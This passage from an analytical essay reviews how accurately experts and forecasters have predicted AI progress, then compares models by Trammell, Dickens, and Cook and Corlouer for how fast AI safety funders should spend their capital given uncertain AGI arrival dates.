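The forecasters' most striking failure was in mathematics. In September 2026, OpenAI published an AI solution to one of the Millennium Prize problems, a set of famous questions that each carry a million-dollar prize. The median LEAP expert had given a 60 percent chance that AI would solve one, or help substantially, by 2040. Todd had given a 7 percent chance of a solution by December 2027. Eric Schmidt, a former chief executive of Google, was one of the few to predict rapid progress in mathematics, and the AI critic Gary Marcus called that forecast "pure fantasy".

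Todd's record is better than most. Of the five formal forecasts he scored, three fell within his stated range, and in the other two he expected much slower progress than occurred. His median forecast of $225 billion in revenue for the leading companies at the end of 2026 may prove too high. Like most other forecasters, he correctly predicted that AI would not yet have had large effects on employment or economic output.

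Todd's explanation for the errors suggests how to correct them. AI progress had sped up in 2024, and in early 2025 nobody knew whether the faster pace would last. Todd often forecast a number halfway between the old trend and the new one, but the new one continued. He also misread low test scores. Progress on many tests follows an S-shaped curve, so a rise from 2 to 4 percent can represent as much improvement as a rise from 10 to 20 percent. Someone who sees the rise from 2 to 4 percent as a gain of only two points will expect the next gain to be small too.

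These scores have weaknesses. Todd chose which forecasts to compare and graded himself, and he made his LEAP forecasts in a hurry. The verdict on company leaders is also looser than the others, because a window whose far end is three times as distant as its near end is easy to hit, and leaders seldom attach probabilities to their statements. The same rule turns Amodei's January 2025 forecast, that AI smarter than almost all humans would most likely arrive in 2026 or 2027, into a window from 2026 to the end of 2033. That window is still early compared with the LEAP experts' dates, but it is no more precise than Metaculus's forecast.

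### The panel's time-horizon forecasts

LEAP's AGI forecast came with a short-term forecast that readers can already check. In the same wave, the Forecasting Research Institute asked forecasters to predict the length of the longest software task that an AI model would complete with 80 percent success by the end of 2026. The best result when the survey opened on 20 April was 1.5 hours. The median forecast was 3.4 hours among experts, 3.5 hours among superforecasters and 3 hours among the public.

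On 8 May, three days before the survey closed, METR measured a time horizon of 3 hours and 6 minutes for Anthropic's Mythos model. This was already above the public's median forecast and less than half an hour below the experts' and superforecasters' medians, with over seven months of the year left. Todd had predicted 6 hours by the end of the year, with a range of about 5 to 9, and in October he thought this was on track. If he is right, the experts' and superforecasters' medians will have been too low by nearly a factor of two.

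The experts' answer implies a rise from 1.5 to 3.4 hours in the eight months to the end of December, which is about 1.2 doublings, or one every seven months. By then, Kokotajlo and colleagues were using doubling times of 4 and 4.5 months. Like Todd a year earlier, the typical panellist seems to have expected slower progress than the recent trend.

The panel's longer forecasts, including 2050 for AGI, may contain the same error. The median expert expected AI to manage eight-hour tasks by 2030. If the length of tasks AI can manage doubles every four months from Mythos's result, it will reach eight hours within six months. Even if it doubles every seven months, it will get there in less than ten months. Taking until 2030 would require a severe slowdown.

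But the two dates are less closely connected than they look. An expert may think that success on tidy software tasks has little to do with outperforming doctors, lawyers and managers. If so, a faster time-horizon trend should hardly change their AGI date. The error shows that the panel was slow to recognise one trend, but not how many years too late its AGI date is.

### How far 18 months of accuracy can support an AGI date

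In the most direct comparison of track records, people with early AGI dates forecast 2025 progress about as accurately as people with late ones. Epoch AI analysed 421 people's forecasts of test scores, revenue and other measures, and compared those who expected human-level AI by 2030 with those who expected it later. The early group predicted higher test scores, but the later group was very slightly more accurate overall, by a margin that could easily be chance.

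| Measure at the end of 2025 | Median forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (AI research tasks; human experts score 1) | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-bench Verified (fixing software) | 88 percent | 80.9 percent |
| Cybench (computer security) | 62 percent | 82 percent |
| OSWorld (simple computer use) | 60 percent | 72.6 percent |
| FrontierMath | 40 percent | 40.7 percent |
| Combined yearly revenue rate of three AI companies | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |

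Half of the forecasters expected human-level AI by 2030. AI Futures Project's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026* notes that their accuracy on the tests would "naively indicate" that AI is roughly on track for that date. But it also reports that forecasters with later dates did similarly well, so the same reasoning would support those dates too.

The two groups could perform equally well because they disagree mainly about what the test scores mean. Someone who expects AGI in 2045 may agree that AI will soon pass every existing test but think the tests leave out most of what makes a worker useful. Epoch AI describes this as a crucial difference between Lifland and Erdil. Even accurate forecasts of test scores can't settle this disagreement.

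Individual results don't settle which AGI forecasts to trust either. Cotra finished third among 413 entrants in the 2025 contest, and three of the AI Futures Project's staff came 10th, 16th and, in Kokotajlo's case, 41st. These good results give some reason to trust their forecasts for the next year or two. But in 2023, Cotra and Kokotajlo gave quite different dates for when remote work would be automated, so people who are good at short-term forecasting can still hold a range of views about AGI.

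The record since then favours fast progress more clearly, and a funder can work out roughly how much to change their mind. The rule is

new odds = old odds × how many times more likely the evidence is on one view than on the other.

Suppose a funder starts with equal confidence in the aggressive and conservative distributions, and judges that the surprises of the past 18 months were twice as likely under the aggressive one as under the conservative one. The odds favoring the aggressive distribution rise from 1:1 to 2:1, which gives it two thirds of the weight. The funder's estimated chance of AGI by the end of 2031 rises from 25 to 33 percent.

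Applying this rule separately to every missed forecast would be a mistake. If the funder counted mathematics, programming, time horizons, revenue and use at work as five independent surprises, each twice as likely on the aggressive view, the odds would be 32:1 and the chance of AGI by the end of 2031 would be 48 percent. But better models both raise test scores and attract customers, so all five probably have much the same cause and are closer to one surprise than to five. The factor of two is a judgement, and a funder who thinks test scores are weak evidence about AGI should use a smaller one.

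Eighteen months is also short compared with the periods that AGI forecasts cover. It is much easier to forecast whether a trend will continue for one more year than for ten, because over ten years companies may run short of chips or money, or governments may intervene. People at AI companies have an advantage in short-term forecasts because they can see unreleased models, but that advantage shrinks as forecasts reach further ahead.

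Experts and superforecasters underestimated AI progress in the 2022 tournament and again on LEAP, after several years in which to learn from the first mistake. This is a good reason to treat LEAP's 2050 and the 2023 survey's 2047 as probably too late, but not to replace them with a particular earlier year. This track record is mostly relevant to the early part of the distribution, because it provides almost no evidence about the chance that progress stalls and AGI does not arrive before 2060.

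The arrival of AI that can do all AI research will soon provide a better test of these forecasts than test scores do, because people with early and late AGI dates disagree about when it will happen. Lifland and colleagues think such AI will probably arrive in 2027. Mowshowitz puts the chance somewhat below 50 percent, but would be surprised if nothing close to it had arrived by the end of 2028, barring a deliberate slowdown. If it arrives in 2027, LEAP's dates will be very hard to defend. If nothing close to it has arrived by the end of 2028, the people who have forecast AI best over the past 18 months will have been wrong about the step that matters most for AGI.

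## A simple spending rule applied to two timelines

A funder who has settled on an arrival distribution still has to use it to set a spending rate, the share of its capital to spend each year. The usual starting point is a fund with no deadline. The economist Philip Trammell has made the best-known case for such a fund spending very slowly.

### Patience when there is no deadline

Phil Trammell points out in a podcast interview that US shares have returned over 7 percent a year above inflation for a century (Wiblin, Lempel and Harris, 2020, *Phil Trammell on how becoming a ‘patient philanthropist’ might allow you to...*). At that rate, money doubles about every ten years and grows roughly a thousandfold in a hundred.

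Investment growth has to be weighed against the cost of doing good, which may also rise. *A Simple Case for Patient Philanthropy* compares a long-run return on global shares of 5.2 percent a year with income growth of 2.62 percent a year among the world's poorest. If a gift's benefit is proportional to its size relative to the recipient's income, the good a donor can do by waiting grows by about 2.5 percent a year and doubles in 28 years.

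Trammell expects this gap to last because most investors are impatient. They care more about their own wellbeing now than later, and more about themselves than their descendants, so they demand a return that more than makes up for the wait. A donor who cares equally about people at all times can earn that return without minding the delay. Later donors will also know more about what works, and may find a better opportunity than any available today.

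Even a perfectly patient donor should discount the future somewhat. *Estimating the philanthropic discount rate* bases the rate on the chances of extinction, of someone seizing the money, of the fund's managers abandoning its purpose, and of good opportunities disappearing. Trammell's rule of thumb is to spend a share of the fund equal to this rate each year. The rule assumes that each doubling of yearly spending adds the same impact and that the present is a typical time to give.

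The share to spend each year doesn't depend on the investment return. Call the return r and the discount rate d. If the donor spends a share d each year, the fund and the yearly budget both grow at about r − d. A dollar saved for a year grows by r, but it has a chance d of being wasted, and an extra dollar does proportionally less good because the budget is r − d larger. These effects cancel out, so a saved dollar does as much good as one spent today.

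Trammell estimated in the interview that donors in effective altruism, a movement to find the most effective ways to do good, were spending about 5 percent of their assets a year, and thought this was a little too fast. *Discounting for patient philanthropists* (Trammell, 2020) concluded that patient donors should invest most of their resources in most circumstances. Founders Pledge, a charity for entrepreneurs who give, acted on this idea by launching a fund with $1 million (*Announcing the Patient Philanthropy Fund*). Inside Philanthropy (2021) reported that the fund's target was $100 million.

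Some people with equally long horizons disagree. *Patient vs urgent longtermism has little direct bearing on giving now vs later* tentatively recommends that donors spend rather than save, whether they want to influence the distant future directly or think the next few decades are decisive.

### What a possible deadline changes

Trammell made an exception for AI. Someone who expects transformative AI within about a decade has, in his words, "a very important and fleeting opportunity for spending". He found the answer ambiguous for someone who expects it later, because an even better opportunity might come along first.

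The log rule shows roughly how much timelines change the spending rate. Suppose AGI makes the fund useless, either by ending in disaster or by solving the problems the fund was for. The yearly chance of AGI is then added to the discount rate. A steady chance of 13 percent a year gives a median wait of five years, as in the aggressive distribution, so a donor who would otherwise spend 1 percent a year should spend about 14 percent. With a steady chance of 2.7 percent, the median wait is about 25 years, as in the conservative distribution, and the same donor should spend under 4 percent a year.

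This rule assumes that donors cannot affect how AGI turns out, but AI safety funders hope to. Trammell agreed in the interview that an extinction risk of 1 percent a year barely changes the best spending schedule if nobody can reduce the risk, and matters far more if donors can.

### Dickens's first model

Michael Dickens, a donor who also researches when to give, built a model in which money can reduce the risk. Because people reason badly about compound growth, he wanted to check the intuition that donors should spend faster if AGI will arrive sooner (*How Do AI Timelines Affect Giving Now vs. Later?*, 2021).

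In the model, all AI safety donors share one pool of capital. Once a decade, they choose how much of it to spend on safety research, and the rest earns a return. The time until AGI arrives and the amount of research needed to make it safe are both unknown. Each follows a log-normal distribution, so a value below half the median is as likely as one above twice the median, and very large values have some probability. If donors have funded enough research by the time AGI arrives, humanity survives and can use the remaining capital; otherwise, everyone dies.

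The best schedule is the one with the highest total, over all decades, of

chance that AGI arrives in that decade × chance that research so far is enough × log(capital left).

| Median wait for AGI | Best spending rate |
|---|---|
| One decade | 5 percent a year in the first decade, then 1 to 2 percent |
| About three decades (2050) | A peak of 3 percent a year in the decades around the median |
| 100 years | Nothing for 50 years, then about 1 percent a year |

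As intuition suggests, shorter waits mean faster spending, but these rates are low. Even if the median arrival date for AGI is only ten years away, donors would spend no faster than Trammell thought they already were.

The main reason is the last term in the formula, which gives value to money left over after AGI. If a fund has 100 units, spending half of it lowers the natural logarithm of what's left from 4.6 to 3.9. The donors should therefore do this only if it raises the chance of survival by more than about 18 percent, for instance from 50 to 59 percent. Spending everything would never be worthwhile, because the logarithm of zero is minus infinity.

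The result also depends on the choice of units, which is arbitrary. If we call the same fund 10 units, spending half of it must now raise the chance of survival from 50 to 72 percent to be worthwhile. This is because the formula gives a value of zero to both extinction and survival with exactly one unit of money.

An earlier draft of the model gave leftover money no value and only minimised the chance of extinction. In that version, donors spent a much larger share of their money each decade. When waits were short and returns were low, they saved until around the decade of greatest risk, then spent everything that remained. Dickens dropped this version because it seemed to make the answer too easy, since donors should obviously spend a lot on safety research if money can buy nothing else.

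William Kiely, commenting on the post, preferred the earlier version of the model. He argued that if friendly AGI secures an enormously valuable future, having somewhat more money left when it arrives adds almost nothing, so donors should make survival as likely as they can. Dickens replied that the newer model wasn't necessarily more accurate but gave a stronger result, because shorter timelines still meant faster spending even when money had another use. That is a fair reason to use the model to test an intuition, but not to adopt 3 or 5 percent as a budget. A funder who agrees with Kiely should expect to spend considerably more.

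The model also favours waiting because it assumes that money turns into research instantly and at any scale. Its donors can do nothing for 50 years and then start from scratch at no disadvantage, whereas real donors would have no researchers to hire. Donors in the model also make decisions only once a decade, so it treats AGI in three years the same as AGI in nine.

### Equal spending until AGI arrives

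Five years later, Dickens had to decide when to spend a personal donor-advised fund (an account reserved for charitable gifts). The money came from a job at a tech startup and was probably most of what Dickens would donate in a lifetime. *Donation Timing Under Uncertainty About AI Timelines* (Dickens, 2026) proposed a much simpler rule, which assumes that money is worthless after AGI, the opposite of the earlier assumption.

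If Dickens knew when AGI would arrive, the rule would be to give the same amount every year until then. Giving early and giving late each have advantages, and a donor who can't tell which are larger may as well spread the money evenly. That means giving 20 percent of the starting capital each year if AGI is five years away, or 10 percent if it is ten years away.

A donor who thinks those two dates equally likely splits the money in half and spends each half on its own schedule. Total spending is 15 percent of the starting capital a year for five years (half of 20 plus half of 10), then 5 percent a year for the next five if AGI still hasn't arrived.

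The same idea works for any distribution. Let p(T) be the probability that AGI arrives at the end of year T. The share of the starting capital to spend in year t is

the sum of p(T) / T over every T from t onwards.

The donor divides the money among possible AGI dates in proportion to their probability, then spends each date's portion evenly until that date. The yearly shares add up to 100 percent. For a median wait of seven years, Dickens tried a log-normal distribution and a Pareto distribution, which gives more probability to very late dates. Both had the donor spending about 20 percent in the first year and less later on. In 2021, a ten-year median had led to 5 percent. The value of leftover money and the decision to spend evenly explain much more of that fourfold difference than the three-year change in the median does.

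### Budgets for the two distributions

The aggressive distribution has four equally likely dates, at the ends of years 2, 5, 10 and 20. In the first year all four pots are in use, so the share is

0.25 × (1/2 + 1/5 + 1/10 + 1/20) = 21.3 percent.

The conservative distribution uses years 10, 25, 40 and 80, and the same sum gives a first-year share of 4.4 percent. Because the rule only adds up probabilities, a funder who finds the two distributions equally believable can average their budgets, which gives a first-year share of 12.8 percent.

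| Percent of starting capital to spend each year | Aggressive | Conservative | Even mix |
|---|---|---|---|
| Years 1 and 2 | 21.3 | 4.4 | 12.8 |
| Years 3 to 5 | 8.8 | 4.4 | 6.6 |
| Years 6 to 10 | 3.8 | 4.4 | 4.1 |
| Years 11 to 20 | 1.3 | 1.9 | 1.6 |
| Years 21 to 25 | 0 | 1.9 | 1.0 |
| Years 26 to 40 | 0 | 0.9 | 0.5 |
| Years 41 to 80 | 0 | 0.3 | 0.2 |

The earliest dates affect these budgets most. The 25 percent chance of AGI at the end of year 2 accounts for 12.5 of the aggressive funder's 21.3 points, more than the other three dates together. Quartile years can therefore be a poor guide to spending. The pooled forecast that gives the aggressive distribution a quarter of the weight has the same quartile years as the conservative forecast, but its first-year share is 8.6 percent, almost twice the conservative share.

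### The cost of each error

The next table shows how much of the starting capital each funder has spent by the time AGI arrives.

| AGI arrives at the end of | Aggressive plan | Conservative plan | Even mix |
|---|---|---|---|
| Year 2 (2028) | 42.5 percent | 8.9 percent | 25.7 percent |
| Year 5 (2031) | 68.8 percent | 22.2 percent | 45.5 percent |
| Year 10 (2036) | 87.5 percent | 44.4 percent | 65.9 percent |
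| Year 25 (2051) | 100 percent | 73.4 percent | 86.7 percent |
| Year 40 (2066) | 100 percent | 87.5 percent | 93.8 percent |

If AGI arrives at the end of 2028, a conservative funder who started with $100 million still has $91 million. The rule assumes that money is worthless after AGI, so that $91 million is wasted. The aggressive funder also wastes more than half the fund, because even the aggressive plan is based on a 75 percent chance that AGI arrives later.

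The opposite error takes longer to show. If AGI hasn't come by the end of 2036, the aggressive funder has $12.5 million left and the conservative funder has $55.6 million. If AGI then comes in 2066, the aggressive funder will have had no money for the previous 20 years. The aggressive funder also gives up growth. It spends about $34 million more than the conservative funder in the first two years, and at 5 percent a year that money would have grown to over $100 million by the end of 2051.

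Spending too early is less wasteful than these figures suggest, because early grants can go on doing good, whereas money left unspent when AGI arrives has bought nothing. But early grants can also go to the wrong projects, and a funder who has already spent the money can't redirect it when better ideas appear. The even mix limits both losses. The funder still has 34 percent of the fund after ten years without AGI, but has spent only 26 percent if AGI comes after two.

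### Recalculating as the years pass

Dickens advises working out the budget afresh before each donation. Suppose the aggressive funder follows the plan for two years, AGI doesn't come, and 57.5 percent of the fund remains. The three remaining dates are now 3, 8 and 18 years away, with a third of the probability each. The new share is

1/3 × (1/3 + 1/8 + 1/18) = 17.1 percent of what remains,

or just under 10 percent of the starting capital. Spending has fallen by more than half, although the funder still thinks AGI could come within three years. The funder with the even mix would spend 10.3 percent of what remains, and would now put 43 percent of the weight on the aggressive distribution instead of 50.

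The original plan had the aggressive funder spending 8.8 percent of the starting capital in year 3, a little less than the recalculated amount. The difference shows a flaw in the rule, which is that a funder who recalculates every year will spend faster than originally planned, without any news to justify it. The change is even bigger when the funder recalculates after one year, having learned nothing because neither distribution allowed for AGI by then. The nearest date is then one year away, and the rule assigns it a quarter of the remaining money, to spend at once. This raises the aggressive funder's second-year spending from 21.3 to 27.8 percent of the starting capital.

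The pots overlap, but the rule doesn't account for this when it sets the size of the pot for year 2. If AGI arrives at the end of that year, the money already spent from the pots for years 5, 10 and 20 will have helped too.

If impact rises with the logarithm of yearly spending, as Trammell assumes, the best plan avoids this problem. Ignoring investment returns, the funder should spend each year in proportion to the chance that AGI hasn't arrived by the start of that year. The share of the budget spent in the first year is then 1 divided by the mean number of years until AGI.

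| First-year share | Dickens's rule | Logarithmic impact |
|---|---|---|
| Aggressive (mean 9.25 years) | 21.3 percent | 10.8 percent |
| Even mix (mean 24 years) | 12.8 percent | 4.2 percent |
| Conservative (mean 38.75 years) | 4.4 percent | 2.6 percent |

A funder who recalculates under the logarithmic plan gets the same budget as before unless something has changed. The plan's weakness is that the mean depends heavily on the latest dates, which forecasters know least about. In both columns, the aggressive funder should spend at least four times as fast as the conservative one. But the amounts differ between columns by a factor of two or three, so a funder shouldn't take 21 percent, or any other single figure, as what short timelines require.

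### What the rule leaves out

Dickens left out investment returns, assuming about 5 percent a year above inflation, and thought that including them would make little difference. To include a return r, replace 1/T in the rule with

r / (1 − (1 + r)^(−T)),

the constant amount that a fund of one dollar can pay at the end of each year for T years. At 5 percent, the aggressive funder's first-year share rises from 21.3 to 24.5 percent, which is indeed a modest change. The conservative funder's rises from 4.4 to 7.7 percent, because money set aside for 2066 or 2106 has decades to grow. Returns raise spending here because the rule calls for equal amounts every year, and a growing fund can afford larger ones. Some donors expect far higher returns from AI companies, which would matter for short waits as well.

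Other donors' spending can change the answer in either direction. Trammell (2021), in *Dynamic public good provision under time preference heterogeneity*, modelled donors who support the same cause but differ in patience. In the simplest cases, patient donors spend nothing at first and impatient ones spend nothing later, so a patient donor among impatient ones should save. AI safety may be in the opposite position. Peter McCluskey, replying to Dickens, expects other people's donations to grow as they become wealthier and more worried about AI, and Manifund's *Contra MacAskill on saving money for the intelligence explosion* argues that this new money will grow faster than investments in AI. If so, the field will have plenty of money later and too little now, and a donor should give sooner than the rule suggests. Results depend on the total that all donors spend each year, so a small donor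 can do more good by giving in the years with the least funding than by spreading one fund evenly.

The rule also assumes there are enough good projects to fund. An aggressive funder with $1 billion would have to find $213 million of grants in each of the first two years, and under the original plan would then cut spending to about $88 million in the third. Organisations that had hired staff with the early grants would have to lay off many of them because AGI hadn't arrived on the first possible date. A smoother distribution would make the fall in spending more gradual but wouldn't prevent it.

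One reader of Dickens's 2021 post thought that Open Philanthropy's saving depended on whether it could find good projects and had little to do with timelines. The reader was more interested in how to divide people's work between safety research and recruiting more researchers. Dickens applied the 2021 model to this question, assuming that the field had 1 percent of the researchers it needed, recruiting grew the field by 20 percent a year, and the median date for AGI was 2050. The best plan put everything into recruiting until 2050. On the aggressive distribution, following this plan would probably mean that AGI arrived before anyone had done any research. A funder setting a budget therefore has to know how long each kind of spending takes to produce results. A fuller model of the spending schedule can include these delays, unlike a rule based only on dates.

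## A mathematical model of the best spending schedule

The best spending schedule depends on what the money buys, how long the results stay useful and how hard it is to make AGI safe, as well as on when AGI arrives. Cook and Corlouer (2022) built a model that includes all of these in *The optimal timing of spending on AGI safety work*. They tentatively concluded that AI safety funders together should spend at least 5 percent of their capital a year, and in some cases up to 35 percent. They estimated that funders were then spending at most 3 percent.

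### Money, research and influence

The model has a single funder who controls all the money set aside for reducing risks from AI. The funder can save the money or spend it on research or influence. Research covers technical knowledge, skilled researchers and safe AI models. Influence is the degree of control over how companies develop AGI, whether through personal contacts or laws.

Three equations give the yearly change in money (M), research (R) and influence (I):

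M′ = r × M − x_R − x_I

R′ = x_R^η × R^α + λ × R

I′ = c × x_I^η × I^α + λ × I

Here x_R and x_I are the amounts spent each year on research and influence, and r is the growth rate of saved money. Research and influence each have their own values of η, α and λ.

| Input | Meaning | Research | Influence |
|---|---|---|---|
| η | How much more a larger yearly budget buys (1 would mean no diminishing returns) | 0.3 | 0.2 |
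| α | Whether having more makes further gains cheaper (above 0) or dearer (below 0) | 0 | 0.3 |
| λ | Yearly growth or decay of what the funder already has | −0.03 | −0.25 |

With η at 0.3, doubling a year's research budget produces only 1.23 times as much new research. Spending $100 million a year for three years produces about 2.2 times as much research as spending $300 million in one year, so saving all the money for the end is wasteful.

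Influence decays much faster than research. About 14 percent of the influence bought in 2022 would be left in 2030, compared with 79 percent of the research. Influence also gets more expensive as more groups compete for it, which the model represents with a falling factor, c. The authors set c at 1 in 2015 and 0.6 in 2022, and expected it to fall eventually to 0.02. At that level, a dollar would buy a thirtieth of the influence it bought in 2022.

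The funder starts with $4 billion. Savings grow by 20 percent a year at first, and the rate then falls towards 8.5 percent, roughly the historical return on US shares. The higher starting rate includes money from new donors.

### From preparedness to the chance of success

Research and influence combine into a single number, preparedness:

S = (γ × R^ρ + (1 − γ) × I^ρ)^(1/ρ)

The weight γ sets how much research matters compared with influence, and ρ sets how easily one can replace the other. At ρ = 1 they are perfect substitutes, while at very negative ρ, whichever is scarcer limits preparedness. The paper sets γ = 0.6 and ρ = 0.3. If research and influence start out equal, doubling research then raises preparedness by 54 percent, doubling influence raises it by 34 percent, and doubling both doubles it.

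The chance that AGI goes well, if it arrives at a given moment, is an S-shaped function of preparedness at that moment:

Q = 1 / (1 + e^(−l × (S − S₀)))

S₀ is the preparedness needed for a 50 percent chance of success, and l sets how steeply the chance rises around that point. (One published version of the post omits the "1 /" by mistake.) The user defines "success", for example as AGI not causing an existential catastrophe.

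The funder doesn't know when AGI will arrive, so the model weights the chance of success at each date by the probability density of AGI arriving then, p(t), and adds up the results:

U = ∫ Q(t) × p(t) × e^(−d × t) dt

The discount rate d accounts for the chance that another catastrophe, or anything else, makes the funder's work useless. The paper sets d at 2 percent a year, so a success in 2100 counts for 21 percent as much as one in 2022.

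### Finding the best schedule

The authors find the schedule with the highest U by using optimal control, the mathematics of steering a system over time. It assigns a price v to each of the three stocks, equal to what one more unit would add to U. At every moment, the best spending makes this sum as large as possible:

Q × p × e^(−d × t) + v_M × M′ + v_R × R′ + v_I × I′

The first term is the contribution of success at that moment, and the others are the value of the changes in money, research and influence. At the maximum, the last dollar spent on research is worth exactly as much as a dollar saved:

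v_R × η × x_R^(η − 1) × R^α = v_M

A similar condition applies to influence. Research bought in a given year can help only if AGI arrives later, so its value depends on the probability of AGI at each later date and on how much a little more research would help then. If AGI is likely to arrive early, research is valuable now and the funder has less reason to save.

The funder starts with known amounts of money, research and influence, and must have no money left at the end of the period. A computer adjusts the spending schedule until it fits both the starting amounts and the final balance of zero. The resulting schedule may be better than every slight variation of it but worse than a very different one. The researchers searched further to avoid this, but can't guarantee that they found the best schedule.

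### The recommended rates

The results cover three median dates for AGI and three levels of difficulty. The chance of success if AGI had arrived in 2022 is 25 percent for an easy problem, 10 percent for a medium one and 4 percent for a hard one. The table gives the best average annual spending from 2022 to 2030, as a percentage of capital.

| Difficulty | Median 2030 | Median 2040 | Median 2050 |
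|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 25 | 18 | 15 |
| Medium | 30 | 12 | 10 |
| Hard | 35 | 8 | 5 |

These figures are approximate. For a hard problem, the post elsewhere gives 6 percent for the 2040 median, and both 6.5 and 9 percent for the 2050 median. In every case, about half the spending goes to research and half to influence.

Cook and Corlouer also compared the best schedule with spending a constant 4 percent a year, split equally between research and influence. The next table shows how much higher U is on the best schedule.

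| Difficulty | Median 2030 | Median 2040 | Median 2050 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 37.6 percent | 18.4 percent | 11.8 percent |
| Medium | 39.3 percent | 14.9 percent | 12.0 percent |
| Hard | 12.3 percent | 5.85 percent | 1.55 percent |

The post is inconsistent here too, since its discussion puts the gain for a medium problem and a 2040 median at around 30 percent, twice the figure in the table. The gains are relative, so if the slower plan gives a 5 percent chance of success, a 12 percent improvement raises it to only 5.6 percent.

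The paper also reports how U changes with the funder's starting capital. For a medium problem and a 2040 median, its figures suggest that spending 4 percent instead of following the best schedule lowers U about as much as losing a fifth of the starting capital. This comparison is rough because the two sets of results use slightly different inputs.

The best schedule usually does 5 to 15 percent better than spending only the returns, which in the model still means spending an average of about 14 percent of the fund a year from 2022 to 2030. In the four slowest cases in the first table, the best schedule spends less than the returns, so the fund keeps growing.

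The highest rates would have required an enormous expansion of grantmaking. Spending 35 percent of $4 billion in a year means $1.4 billion in grants. Open Philanthropy spent $80 million on AI risk in 2021. The FTX Future Fund, a charity financed by the cryptocurrency exchange FTX, had granted about $31 million for AI risk by October 2022.

### Why the rates are higher than in Dickens's first model

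In Dickens's 2021 model, the best spending rate never exceeded 5 percent a year, even when the median AGI date was ten years away. Cook and Corlouer's model gives 25 to 35 percent with a 2030 median, which was eight years away in 2022. The two-year difference in medians can't explain such a large gap.

The main reason is probably that Cook and Corlouer give no value to money left over after AGI. Dickens's 2026 rule and the discarded draft of the 2021 model also give it no value, and both lead to much faster spending.

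Cook and Corlouer assume diminishing returns to spending, which also favours an early start, whereas donors in Dickens's model lost nothing by waiting and then spending heavily. The 20 percent growth rate makes early spending easier too, because a fund that grows quickly can spend more without shrinking.

### When a harder problem means slower spending

A harder problem calls for faster spending if AGI is likely by 2030, but slower spending if the median forecast is 2040 or 2050. This reversal comes from the S-shaped curve. For a 50 percent chance of success, preparedness must rise from its 2022 level by about 5.5 units for an easy problem, 22 for a medium one and 64 for a hard one.

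Until the chance of success reaches 50 percent, each extra unit of preparedness raises it by more than the one before. A funder with a hard problem and plenty of time can therefore do well by letting the money grow and spending more later. If the median forecast for AGI is 2030, there probably won't be time to wait, so the funder spends heavily straight away. If the problem is easy, modest early spending helps a lot, and saving is less attractive even when AGI is probably decades away.

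This can justify preparing mainly for dates that the funder thinks unlikely. The paper gives an example in which the median date for AGI is 2030, but the best plan still saves for a later arrival. The chance of success is only 0.1 percent at first, but success becomes achievable after some decades of work. The discount rate is only 0.5 percent, and research can largely replace influence, so the rising price of influence matters less. Under most other inputs, a funder with early timelines should not save for late arrival.

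Spending quickly now can also be the best plan when AGI is unlikely to arrive soon. With a median arrival date of 2050 and a problem of medium difficulty, this is true if research is a poor substitute for influence and influence is losing value or becoming more expensive. The funder then buys influence while it is cheap. The paper recommends studying this case further because the opportunity would not last.

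### A warning shortly before AGI

The main results assume that AGI arrives without warning. In one variant, the funder learns that AGI is six months away and spends 10 percent of the remaining money before it arrives, which raises U by 36 percent. With a year's warning and 20 percent of the money spent, U rises by 56 percent. The prospect of a warning also raised the best spending rate before any warning came, which surprised the researchers.

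Trammell, commenting on the post, found an error in this part of the model. The value of spending before the warning, relative to spending after it, depends on the unit used to measure money. The default η for research is 0.3 before the warning and 0.05 after it. Measured in millions, $100 million a year is 100, which produces 4.0 units of research before the warning and 1.3 after it. Measured in billions, it is 0.1, which produces 0.5 units before and 0.9 after. Early spending is therefore three times as productive as late spending when money is measured in millions, but about half as productive when it is measured in billions.

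Cook replied that the main results aren't affected, because they include no spending after a warning. One solution would be to use the same η in both periods and multiply the later results by a constant. In a later comment, Cook called the original method "subtly problematic" but had not calculated corrected results, so the gains of 36 and 56 percent are unreliable.

The effect on earlier spending is also unclear. Cook adds in a reply that if a warning brings many good opportunities, the spending schedule in the main results is probably too fast, which is the opposite of the flawed calculation's result.

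### How the rates respond to the inputs

The authors changed one input, or a related group of inputs, at a time.

| Change | Effect on the best early spending rate |
|---|---|
| Discount rate of 5 percent instead of 2 | Higher |
| Savings grow more slowly | Lower |
| Returns to spending diminish less sharply | Higher |
| Ten times as much money at the start | Much higher |
| Research and influence are very poor substitutes | Higher |
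| Existing research makes further research cheaper | Higher |
| Existing research makes further research dearer | Higher |

A richer funder can reach the steep part of the success curve quickly, while a poorer one does better by saving until it can reach it. The last two rows look contradictory, and the paper offers no explanation for the higher rate when research gets more expensive. The effect could be real, or the computer could have missed a better schedule.

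The arrival distribution matters a great deal when a funder's beliefs change completely, but much less when they change slightly. Cook (2022), in *How important are accurate AI timelines for the optimal spending schedule*, compared an early distribution (quartile years of 2025, 2027 and 2030) with a late one (2030, 2039 and 2060). For a medium problem, a funder who went from near certainty in the late distribution to near certainty in the early one, and changed plans to match, would gain 35 or 40 percent (the post gives both figures). A funder who made the opposite change would gain about 20 percent.

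If the problem is hard, funders who were wrongly confident that AGI would come early gain the most, because they would otherwise spend money they will need later. Moving from 40 to 60 percent confidence in one of the distributions barely changes the best schedule. Cook was less sure of these results than of the original ones, but they suggest that a funder who takes both early and late dates seriously needn't rewrite its budget after every new forecast.

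### How far to trust the numbers

Cook estimated the model's roughly 40 inputs after thinking about each for at least five minutes, "sometimes no more". Corlouer does not necessarily endorse the estimates. Many of the ranges are very wide. For example, Cook's 90 percent interval for the decay of influence corresponds to a half-life of about three months to nearly five years.

After a reader suggested treating the inputs as uncertain, Cook drew values for nearly all of them at random and looked for schedules that did well on average. The best constant spending rate was 4 to 6 percent a year. If the rate could change once, in 2030, the best plan was to spend about 8 percent a year before then and 6 percent afterwards.

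These rates are well below most rates in the main results. A constant rate has to work for decades, so some of the difference comes from ruling out schedules that start fast and then slow down. Even so, the results support spending at more than the 2022 rate of 1 to 3 percent, but they don't support the 35 percent quoted from the same post. Cook used few samples and considered the results preliminary.

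A second model in the post counts skills, trust and knowledge, as well as money, as part of the community's capacity. The community can build this capacity or use it up on work that helps immediately but soon loses its value. The best rate for using it up was 5 to 10 percent a year with a median AGI arrival date of 2030, and no more than about 3 percent with later medians. These rates can't be compared directly with spending rates, because hiring and training count as building capacity. The fitted distribution also gave AGI very little chance of arriving in the first few years, and according to the post, a higher chance would make early spending faster.

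Cook and Corlouer think the model's biggest weakness is that it leaves out research paid for by anyone other than the funder, especially if AGI is decades away. They argue that outside research can be ignored if there is little of it, and that the funder's schedule would be unimportant if there were a lot. But AI companies and governments could easily do a substantial part of the work without doing all of it, and the best schedule would then depend on when they did it and what they neglected.

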